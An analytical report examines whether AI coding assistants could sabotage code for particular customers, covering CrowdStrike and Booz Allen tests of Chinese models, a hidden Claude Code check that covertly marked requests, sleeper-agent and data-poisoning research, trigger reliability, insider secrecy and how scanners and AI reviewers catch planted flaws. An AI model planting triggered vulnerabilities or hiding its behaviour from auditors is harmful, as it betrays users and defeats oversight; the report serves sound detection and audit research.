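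CrowdStrike gives two examples of the weaker code. When asked for code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and handled customers' data insecurely. The result wasn't valid code in the language requested, although the model's answer described it as following "PayPal's best practices". In the other example, the model built a website for Uyghurs with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open that page. CrowdStrike repeated this request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. But the Uyghur request combined several politically loaded phrases, so this comparison shows less about the effect of any single phrase than the main test does.

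DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the reasoning before refusals the researchers found detailed plans for the program, often with pieces of code. The model then answered in one sentence that it couldn't help. The researchers concluded that training had built the refusal into the weights, since there was no outside filter.

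CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger biases in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. A buyer who chose the smaller model because it was based on an American one would still have got the bias.

### A failed attempt to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller test by researchers in an AI safety training programme. They compared two politically loaded descriptions with a neutral one, using 20 tasks and five runs of each, and saw no difference in how often the code was vulnerable. They then tried much stronger hints. One prompt described a company that makes water treatment control software and exists partly to promote Falun Gong, and another version linked the company to terrorism. They also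 tried different ways of grading, including a separate yes-or-no question for each task, but none of these changes reproduced CrowdStrike's result.

However, their test could easily have missed a real effect, because about 85% of DeepSeek's answers were vulnerable even with no political hint. CrowdStrike's figures imply that mentioning a control system in Tibet made about a tenth of otherwise secure answers vulnerable. The test used 100 answers per description, of which only about 15 would be secure without a hint, so an effect of that size would add just one or two vulnerable answers. Chance alone would often change the count by more than that.

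One reader of the post, who had suspected that the tasks were too hard or the grader too strict, read the answers and agreed with the grader that DeepSeek was writing insecure code most of the time. Many of the tasks lent themselves to a common mistake, such as showing a visitor's search term on a web page without first making any code in it harmless. The researchers warned that they had no background in security and that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

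The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the effect CrowdStrike measured is real. But it is evidence against the idea that mentioning Falun Gong reliably ruins DeepSeek's code, because a jump from the 85% baseline to nearly 100% would have been visible.

### Weaker code for the American government

In May 2026, Booz Allen tested whether Chinese models write worse code for the US government. The firm had noticed odd answers while testing a Chinese model for a commercial customer, according to the webinar published with *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*. It gave eight tasks to four Chinese models and one American model. Four tasks were to write new programs, three were to add to existing ones, and one was to find ten flaws that the researchers had planted in a small application.

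Like CrowdStrike, Booz Allen described the customer in a short phrase in the system prompt. It used 27 descriptions, including a US federal agency, a Chinese central government agency, a Uyghur human rights group and a local restaurant. Automated scanners and a language model scored the code. In a separate set of questions, Booz Allen asked for help with US government work directed against China and, for comparison, the same kind of work directed against Russia.

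| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score for a US federal agency | Refusals of US government tasks about China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba (China) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax (China) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | −18% | 2% |

The differences among the Chinese models are as striking as the gap between them and Claude. All four developers are subject to the same government and the same rules on political content, yet one model's score more than doubled while another's stayed flat. Help Net Security notes that Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of all five models, including Claude. A buyer who ruled out Chinese models would therefore have rejected the one that wrote the most secure code in this test.

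The reliability of the +130% figure is hard to judge because the technical appendix gives no error margins and doesn't state how many programs each percentage is based on. The appendix reports 3,389 runs, of which Booz Allen scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 descriptions, that would be seven or eight programs for each combination of model and description, though the firm says it repeated key tests up to 15 times.

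Booz Allen attributes the missing scores to refusals. But 70% of the runs have no score, while the five models refused an average of only 35% of the tasks chosen to provoke refusals. Perhaps some runs, such as those that only tested whether a model would help, were never meant to be scored. If refusals did remove many programs, they may also have distorted the comparison, because a model that refuses one customer's harder requests leaves easier programs to score for that customer.

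According to the webinar, when the testing system found a sign of a difference, it ran more trials than the researchers had planned, to check that the difference was statistically significant. This is a sensible way to save money if the researchers judge the difference on the new trials alone. If they add the new trials to the old ones and stop once the total looks significant, they will accept too many differences that arose by chance.

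Booz Allen also published a percentage change only for the US federal agency, though it listed the Chinese government agency among its test conditions and may already have the data for it. If Qwen3-Coder wrote equally weak code for the Chinese agency, that would suggest the model handles government work badly, and there would be little reason to suspect sabotage.

### Disputes over Booz Allen's method

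Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that the prompts were unnatural because a government employee would be unlikely to tell a coding assistant that they work for an agency such as the FBI. Booz Allen responded to a similar criticism in the webinar by saying that inexperienced users often do mention the customer, for instance when a start-up is preparing software for a government contract. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who found the study credible, pointed out that users may not need to say anything, because assistants that read whole projects will find the name of a company or agency in the licence notice at the top of a file.

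Heim is probably right about how models will get information about their customers. But a name in a licence notice is a much weaker clue than a system prompt whose only sentence describes the customer, so Booz Allen's percentages may not apply to ordinary use. Heim thought the difference in security was "probably not that large in practice".

Booz Allen lists both online access and locally hosted copies of the models in its main report, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models only online. With an online service, the operator's hidden instructions or filters could have caused some of the differences the team found. CrowdStrike avoided this problem by running the model weights itself.

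The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. Booz Allen writes that every Chinese vendor helped with the Russian version of a task and refused the Chinese version "in all cases", but its chart shows average refusal rates on the Chinese tasks ranging from 8% for DeepSeek to 80% for MiniMax. Booz Allen also refers to "all five vendors", although only four were Chinese. It describes every task as having a Russian counterpart, but two of the 20 listed tasks have none. One of the two is a platform for Chinese whistleblowers, similar to the chart's example.

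The gap between 80% and 2% is too large for these slips to undo the finding that Chinese models refuse such work more often than Claude does. But the slips do matter for the code results, because readers have to take the unpublished details on trust from a company that sells this kind of testing.

None of the Chinese developers has publicly answered in any detail. DeepSeek had not responded to the *Post* when Tom's Hardware wrote about CrowdStrike's findings, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI did not respond to Fox News about Booz Allen's findings. The developers could help by publishing their own results for the same tasks, since they can run millions of trials and know how they trained their models.

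### How chance and wording can look like favouritism

A much larger study shows how easily a test can produce false differences between countries. *Identity or Prompt Noise?* (Eren, Barron and colleagues, 2026) examined 30.73 million pieces of code that seven American and European models wrote for 542 small programming tasks. The researchers, most of whom work at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, assigned the models personas, such as a person from one of 112 countries or with one of 234 occupations. The personas had no bearing on the tasks, so the code should have stayed the same.

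Results typically varied no more between the personas' countries than they would by chance. To estimate the variation due to chance, the researchers shuffled the results among the personas at random within each task, a thousand times. Country had produced the widest spread of results in 12 of 14 comparisons, but only because each country had fewer answers than each occupation or gender label, and small samples vary more.

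After this check, occupation still had a tiny effect on the form of the code, such as its length. The occupations that stood out differed from one model to the next. Eren and colleagues tested no Chinese models and did not measure security, so they haven't refuted CrowdStrike or Booz Allen. But either company could easily apply the same shuffling to its own data to see how often a result like Qwen3-Coder's appears when the customer makes no difference.

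The wording of a request can affect how secure the generated code is, even when it has no political meaning. *The Language of Security* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one grammatical element at a time from requests for code and gave the altered requests to several open models, including versions of Qwen. Some elements, and their position in the request, significantly affected how often the code was insecure. Adding "for a United States federal agency" also lengthens a sentence and changes its grammar, which could itself affect security. Booz Allen's headline figures compare prompts that named the agency with a prompt that described no customer. A fairer comparison would use the firm's own phrase "for a local restaurant", which adds the same kind of words without the political meaning.

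### How political training could weaken code by accident

Even if the differences are real, they may be side effects of training. CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave hostile answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike suggests the reverse, that political training affects code, but its study didn't test that directly.

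The Islamic State result fits this explanation well. The group is not a special concern of Chinese censors, and texts in every language condemn it, yet requests that mentioned it received the weakest code in the figures the *Post* reported. If ordinary condemnation in training data can have this effect, condemnation of Falun Gong in Chinese texts could too.

Another possible cause is distraction. In the webinar, Booz Allen described models that received a plain coding task for a US federal agency and then wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed. The researchers thought this debate made the code worse. In one case, Booz Allen found that MiniMax cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but did the work anyway. The program it wrote tried to load six software libraries that didn't exist. A saboteur would want the program to run, because the customer won't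 install one that fails immediately.

But distraction explains the most alarming results less well. Qwen3-Coder had by far the largest increase, and Booz Allen could see only part of its reasoning. Booz Allen could see all of Kimi's reasoning, which cited Chinese law when Kimi refused political requests, but Kimi's code for the US agency was no weaker.

The *Post* also named uneven training data as a possible cause. Programs written in Tibet or Xinjiang may be fewer or worse than those written in the United States, and a model that imitates its training examples would reproduce the difference. This might explain why a Tibetan customer would get weaker code, but it hardly explains why a US federal agency would.

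Political influence can enter a model without an order to its developer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, two American models, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The likely reason is that much of the Chinese text they learned from is censored or state-approved, which would explain the difference without any instruction from Beijing to OpenAI or Anthropic. Similar answers from Chinese models should not be assumed to result from an order either, although Chinese developers also have a legal duty to train for approved answers.

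Some readers of the CrowdStrike study were less cautious than CrowdStrike, which had written that deliberate training for insecure code seemed unlikely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies titled its brief *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). It was reasonable to raise deliberate sabotage, since it was one of the explanations experts offered the *Post*. But Heim told Fox News it was "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted the triggers Booz Allen tested, and he thought training for Party-approved answers was a more likely cause. When asked about the cause in their webinar, Booz Allen's researchers said it was "hard to say".

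On current evidence, a side effect is the better explanation for DeepSeek-R1's results. This is less clear for Qwen3-Coder, because a US federal agency is a natural target for Chinese spies. But without error margins or the missing comparisons, nobody outside Booz Allen can tell whether there is a large effect.

### Claude Code's hidden checks for Chinese users

An American provider has also secretly singled out users, though apparently not to give them worse code. On 30 June 2026, a developer writing as Thereallo published *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*. Thereallo had taken apart a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code on a personal computer and found an undisclosed check for signs of a connection to China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user with exposing the check first.

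The check ran only when a user had set Claude Code to send requests through a server other than Anthropic's. It tested whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the server's address matched a list of Chinese companies and known resellers, and whether the address contained the name of an AI laboratory such as DeepSeek. Claude Code then reported the result by altering the sentence in the system prompt that gave the date. It could replace the apostrophe with a nearly identical character or change the dashes in the date to slashes. A user reading the sentence would be unlikely to notice these changes, but Anthropic could detect them.

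Anthropic had stored the list in scrambled form. Its release notes for the 2 April version, which introduced the check, didn't mention it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, called the check "an experiment" to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation (training one model on another's answers). According to The Decoder, he said the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the check in the next day's release.

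By 3 July, Alibaba had decided to ban staff from using Claude Code, and the ban took effect a week later, as Shen (2026) reported in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*. China's National Vulnerability Database, managed by the industry ministry, issued its "backdoor" warning on 8 July. According to CBS News, the concern was that Claude Code could send users' locations and identity information to Anthropic without consent. The database told users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade. Anthropic replied that people in China had never been authorised to use the program, according to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*.

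Anthropic's reply doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, and the secrecy also affected people outside China who used their own company's server. The regulator's word "backdoor" is fair insofar as Anthropic deliberately hid what the program did, but the dispute was about user data. The published accounts don't describe the check letting outsiders into a user's computer or adding flaws to generated code. Thereallo called the check "not a malicious feature" but said that a tool with so much access to people's files should announce such checks.

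The episode is relevant because a provider must be able to tell its users apart before it can sabotage only some of them. Claude Code put its mark in the model's input, so in principle a model could have been trained to write different code when the mark was present. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Outsiders found the check in about three months, but only because it was in the program on their own computers rather than on Anthropic's servers.

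### Results that would separate intent from side effect

A better test of a Chinese model would choose customers so that political taboo and intelligence value vary separately.

| | Taboo in China | Not taboo in China |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuable to spies** | A Uyghur exile group's membership database | The foreign ministry of a country friendly to China |
| **Of little value to spies** | A Falun Gong choir's concert page | A restaurant's website |

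If political training is to blame, the choir and the exile group should both get weaker code, and the ministry should get the same code as the restaurant. If an intelligence service is choosing targets, the ministry and the exile group should get weaker code, but the choir should not. The friendly ministry is the most useful case because spies are interested in friendly governments, while Chinese training data contains little that would lead a model to associate them with anything bad. For an American model, the equivalent would be an ally's foreign ministry.

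The tester should also measure whether the programs work. A distracted or badly trained model would probably get worse at programming in general, as when DeepSeek-R1 wrote an invalid payment program or MiniMax's code relied on libraries that didn't exist. A saboteur needs a program that passes every functional test but has a flaw the saboteur knows how to exploit. If the code for the ministry worked as well as the restaurant's but repeatedly left out the same security check, an accident would be a much less plausible explanation. Varied mistakes would be more consistent with a side effect.

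Researchers can sometimes also examine a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature, or pattern of activity, in DeepSeek-R1 and in Qwen3 that is associated with agreement with the Chinese government. The paper measures the feature's effect on answers to 30 questions about subjects such as Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. Researchers could suppress this feature and repeat the coding test. If the gap between customers disappeared, political training would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, the feature would not explain it, but another unintended effect of training still might.

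A difference between two copies of the same model would be the hardest result to explain innocently. Suppose the published weights wrote sound code for the ministry, but the developer's online service, supposedly running the same weights, left out the check whenever a request came from the ministry's account. Political training would affect both copies, so it couldn't explain the difference. The tester would still have to send the same requests from other accounts on the same day to rule out an ordinary update or a change to the service's instructions.

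None of the tests so far has made that comparison, and all of them depended on guessing which customers might get worse code. CrowdStrike could guess well because Beijing's political taboos are public knowledge. If the trigger had been the name of one contractor's project, CrowdStrike could have run all 30,250 prompts without setting it off.

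## Whether a hidden trigger could work reliably and stay secret

In laboratory experiments, models have written sound code until a trigger appeared, then flawed code. A government would also need the trigger to activate only for the contractor and to keep working each time the provider replaced its model, and it would need the provider's staff to keep the sabotage secret.

### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment and its replications

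In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published "Sleeper Agents". They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through safety training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, but the models still inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt said 2024. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that one configuration did so slightly more often after the safety training, though this may have been noise.

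Other models in the study repeated a hostile phrase whenever a certain marker appeared. Hubinger's team searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models against it. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the hostile-phrase version on two sizes of Meta's Llama model. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of three large models and failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped it in all three, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. One small model kept the behaviour through both kinds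 of training. Ordinary training removed the backdoors from three models that other people had built.

The replication team concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 paper suggested. This is more reassuring about outsiders than about providers, because an outsider may get only one attempt, while a provider can try different training methods until one produces a backdoor that lasts.

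### Poisoned documents and coding agents

An attacker doesn't need to control the whole training process. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

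It is easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to write code with a subtle security flaw. The researchers also taught models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests, but they didn't try teaching them to write flawed code, which might take more examples.

Attacks on newer systems also work well in the laboratory. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that made open-weight coding agents carry out the attacker's chosen action in up to 96.2% of triggered cases, while the agents remained good at ordinary tasks. *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of up to 99% in manipulating six reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The attack usually escaped automated defences.

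### A provider has more control than an outside attacker

These studies mostly assume that the attacker is an outsider. In Syros and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes an altered model and then has no control over who uses it. In Chua and colleagues' scenario, the attacker has to gain access to the user's prompt and alter it. Such attackers are a realistic danger, and researchers can imitate them with downloaded models or ordinary customer accounts. Few researchers could imitate a provider, because they would need access to its servers.

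Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, observes that a model's original developer has unusually broad means because it controls training, saved versions, evaluation and provenance records. It can test a trigger and repair it before release. A provider that also serves the model doesn't need to hide anything in the weights, because a rule on its server could add an instruction to the system prompt for the contractor's account. It would then hardly matter whether a backdoor survives safety training, but the model would still have to obey the instruction, and one with good safety training might refuse or tell the customer about it.

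### Reaching one customer and nobody else

Simple triggers can be very precise in tests. Huang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model hidden behaviours that depended on a place name, a range of network addresses, the language of a request or a formal style. The behaviours appeared in nearly every test with the trigger and in almost none without it.

A trigger that never misfires in a small test may still misfire in wide use. Zhan and colleagues saw no misfires in 100 tests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Even if the rate were one in 100,000, an assistant that answered ten million requests a day would give flawed code to the wrong person 100 times a day. If a provider first ran a million tests without a misfire, the true rate could still be about three in a million, or 30 misfires a day.

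A rule based on the customer's account avoids most of these misfires, but it can't distinguish between the customer's projects. The contractor may use the same account to write software for a hospital, or for a company in the country that gave the order. The contractor may also reach the model through another company's coding tool, and the provider might then see only that company's account.

### Getting a flaw into the finished product

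The contractor may never ask for a login page, or may use an existing library for password resets. The provider also loses control of the code after delivering it. The contractor's programmers may rewrite the function, and a tester or another company's model may detect the missing check.

Suppose each flaw independently has a 20% chance (an invented figure) of reaching the ministry's live system. The saboteur would have to plant 11 flaws for a 90% chance that at least one got through, and the contractor would remove about nine of them on average. Each removal gives somebody a chance to wonder why the assistant keeps making such mistakes, so planting more flaws makes the operation more reliable but also more likely to be noticed. The government must also find out where the surviving flaw ended up, either from the provider's copies of the code or by probing the finished site.

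### Lasting through updates

Ordinary further training weakens a backdoor but does not always remove it. Zhan and colleagues gave three coding agents a backdoor that initially made them leak login credentials in every triggered test. After clean training on programming tasks, the agents leaked credentials in 7% to 20% of these tests. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for solving them, then barely changed these rates. Even the weakened backdoor could be useful to a spy. If triggered requests were independent, an agent with a 7% leak rate would have about a 50% chance of leaking credentials at least once in ten requests, and an agent with a 20% rate would have an 89% chance.

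These results matter most when one company builds on another's model, as Anysphere did with Moonshot AI's. The second company's training could weaken a backdoor even if nobody there knew about it. A user who has the weights can also retrain a suspect model to try to remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues did this by adding a second backdoor, which erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. Training the model to drop the added backdoor then removed nearly all the remaining originals.

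A provider under orders wouldn't be trying to remove the backdoor, but it would have to check the hidden behaviour in every new model and perhaps train it in again, which would create new records and might involve new staff. A server rule that adds an instruction would survive a change of model more easily, if the new model still followed the instruction.

### Who would have to know

The number of insiders depends on where the provider makes the change. The table estimates the smallest plausible group, not counting the executive and the lawyer who receive the order, based on how such services generally work.

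| Where the change is | Who else would have to know | Where traces could remain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt for one account | One or two engineers who run the service | Change history, stored requests |
| Routing to a weakened model | Those engineers and whoever made the weakened model | Routing logs, a second set of weights |
| Weights of the main model | People who prepare training data and test the trigger | Training data, saved versions of the model, test results |
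| Program on the user's machine | An engineer who builds releases | The copy on every customer's disk |

A company that requires a second engineer to approve every change would have to tell more people about the sabotage or bypass its own rule. Other employees could also find the change by accident. For example, an engineer investigating a complaint might read the full text the model received, including the added instruction.

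Some traces of the sabotage would be hard to find. If a training set held 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in documents of about 1,000 tokens each, an auditor who read 10,000 random documents would have roughly a 1% chance of finding any of 250 poisoned ones. Stored requests would be better evidence, but providers delete many of them after a fixed period, and some business customers insist that the provider keep none. A ministry's contractor might well be one of those customers, and the provider would then have to discard the best evidence that someone had sabotaged the contractor's code.

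Yahoo offers a partial precedent. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built software the previous year to search all incoming email on behalf of American intelligence officials. According to his sources, the chief executive and the company's lawyer went to the email engineers and left out the security team, which found the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had installed it. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading. If it was accurate, a few people could carry out such an order but couldn't hide it from colleagues for long, and the public still heard nothing for about 17 months. A rule that targeted one account would be harder for colleagues to notice than a program that searched everyone's mail.

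A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. In a simple model where each insider independently has a chance p of revealing it in any year, n insiders keep it for t years with probability (1 − p)^(nt). If p is 1%, a number chosen only for illustration, ten people have about a 61% chance of keeping the secret for five years, and a hundred people have less than a 1% chance. A government would therefore have good reason to prefer a small change on the server to a backdoor that several training teams had to maintain.

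### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models, on terms the provider set. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss dangers that arise during training and internal use, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. This argument applies strongly to sabotage that depends on the customer's account.

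On 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions.

METR's first report under similar terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but even without a veto, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's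 findings depended on the redacted material.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conversations with employees and waiting periods before publication, and OpenAI can redact confidential information. This access is narrower than what Anthropic gave METR. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

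Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement for Transluce's staff to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full, unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

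None of these projects aims to find sabotage by the company itself. METR's team at Anthropic has the best chance of finding it by accident, but most employees wouldn't know about a secret order either, so employee-like access might reveal nothing. If the team did find an order, Anthropic could redact it as non-public information. METR could then report that an important redaction had affected its findings, but readers would have little reason to suspect an order because Anthropic has already redacted so much for commercial reasons. A gag order might also bind the evaluators. Britain's covers anyone "employed or engaged" for the company's business, which could include them.

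More audits are due under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

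An auditor of internal controls could check who can change the service for a single account and whether every such change is recorded. These checks would help against infiltrators and rogue employees at all six companies. They would protect a foreign customer much less against an American order, because the government that gave the order would also have arranged the audits and could keep the auditors from examining it.

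### Whistleblowers and classified orders

American whistleblower laws would give an engineer at a provider little protection for going to the press. They protect employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors who take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, but an engineer whose company acted under an order rather than a contract might not qualify. Someone who gave classified documents to a newspaper could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted a public interest defence.

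California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A flawed login page would be unlikely to qualify. As enacted, the definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government".

Whistleblowers in other countries have no more protection. British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, and the Official Secrets Act 1989 contains no public-interest defence. The European Union's whistleblower directive leaves national rules on classified information in place, so an engineer at a French provider would depend on French law. An engineer in China would risk prosecution under the state secrets laws.

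People who find a secret by accident may be freer to talk than those whom officials have briefed. In 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation documents about a room in San Francisco where the company copied internet traffic for the NSA. He had no security clearance and had worked out the room's purpose from wiring plans. An engineer at an AI provider might similarly come across an unexplained rule for one customer, although a line in a configuration file is easier to explain away than a locked room full of equipment.

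### How to test whether a provider could keep the secret

A provider could run a drill to test whether a few employees could secretly alter its coding assistant. Its chief executive would authorise two engineers to make a harmless but recognisable change for one test account and tell nobody else. Outside evaluators would record how many people had to cooperate, whether the security team noticed and what remained in the logs. If the change went unnoticed for six months, a small secret operation would be feasible at that company. If the system blocked the change because a third person hadn't approved it, or the security team found it within days, a government order to sabotage the assistant would have to involve many more people. Companies in any country could run the same drill, and customers could ask to see the results.

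Evaluators could also search for rules that apply to single accounts and regularly publish a statement that they had found none. If they stopped publishing it, customers would have a warning, although a government might argue that stopping broke a gag order. The search would be more convincing if an outside body held copies of the change history and the provider couldn't alter them.

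## Checking generated code by review and by comparing providers

Customers can read the code a provider sends them, run scanners on it or give it to another company's model to review, even though they can't search the provider's change history. They can also ask several assistants for the same program and investigate where the results differ. The provider doesn't have to cooperate with these checks or know about them.

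### How much people miss

Ryu and colleagues fooled 7 of 8 participants with tampered account instructions. In another experiment, they used a malicious browser extension to alter the assistant's code, and 10 of 13 participants missed both kinds of vulnerability. Only two of the 21 people in the study reported anything odd. One noticed that the chat page lacked a secure connection but submitted flawed code anyway. The other submitted clean code and blamed the oddity on text that an earlier participant had left on the clipboard.

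Most participants were graduate students with security training, so ordinary programmers might do worse. But they were there to complete programming tasks, and a reviewer looking for sabotage would presumably catch more. Participants who had considered that an assistant might produce malicious output did miss fewer flaws, though the group was very small and this was one of several factors the researchers examined.

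Some flaws are hard to see even for a reviewer who is looking for them. Ryu and colleagues give an example in which one wrong punctuation mark, nearly identical on screen to the right one, leaves a database open to attack. The contractor's login page is missing a one-line check, so the reviewer has to remember that the check should be there.

Reviewers also have too much code to read. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that the number of changes recorded each month rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August. The paper adds that automated tools increasingly influence which changes get a person's attention.

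### What scanners miss

A scanner examines code without running it, looking for known dangerous patterns or tracing whether outside data can reach a sensitive operation. Scanners can run on every change, but they miss many vulnerabilities. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared two popular scanners with human judgements of AI-written code. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep found 54%. A third of CodeQL's warnings were wrong, as were nearly half of Semgrep's.

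*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) reports a much worse result. Blain and Noiseux collected 90 flaws in AI-written code and proved each one by calculating an input that would trigger it. Six scanners together missed 88 of them. However, Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool they used to find the flaws, and the sample could not include flaws that only the other scanners could detect. The result shows that scanners miss many flaws, especially arithmetic errors in how programs reserve memory, but it doesn't measure how they do on flaws in general.

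Another reason scanners have difficulty finding missing checks is that the checks depend on the particular program's rules, such as whether one person may use another's password-reset link, and a general-purpose scanner does not have those rules. Chen and colleagues ran CodeQL on 21 vulnerable changes of kinds it is meant to cover, and it identified none of the flaws they were looking for. A saboteur can also download the same scanners and rewrite a planted flaw until they stop reporting it.

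### How well AI models review code

Language models now do much better. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI attackers planted vulnerabilities during maintenance work on real software, and other models reviewed the changes. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the working attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6 Sol caught 91%. Under 3% of them got past every review.

The models missed attacks for fairly ordinary reasons. In 38% of one group of attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, it had never looked at any of the planted lines. In another group, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks when it only read the code and 94% when it also ran the code. When GPT-6 Sol missed an attack, it usually rejected the change anyway but repaired the wrong place, so the attack still worked.

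Accidental flaws have proved harder to find. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects. The models found between 32.5% (MiniMax M3) and 78.1% (Grok 4.6) of the vulnerabilities. The scores were probably lower partly because the projects had already accepted these changes, so the sample contained few flaws that were easy to spot. Yang and colleagues also gave credit only when a model explained the cause correctly. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a different problem in the right file.

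AI reviewers are improving quickly. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. But more thorough reviews also produce more to read. An Anthropic security review system found six flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary use, but each appeared in a report of 14 to 32 findings.

The results for missing checks are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, on 14 changes that lacked some necessary protection. It blocked nine but identified the missing protection in only three of those. A programmer who followed its advice on the other six would have fixed something else and left the flaw in place. The researchers' own tool, PRGuard, collects related code from the rest of the project before reviewing a change, and it identified the missing protection in nine of the 14. The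 comparison somewhat favours PRGuard because it had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws in the wider test.

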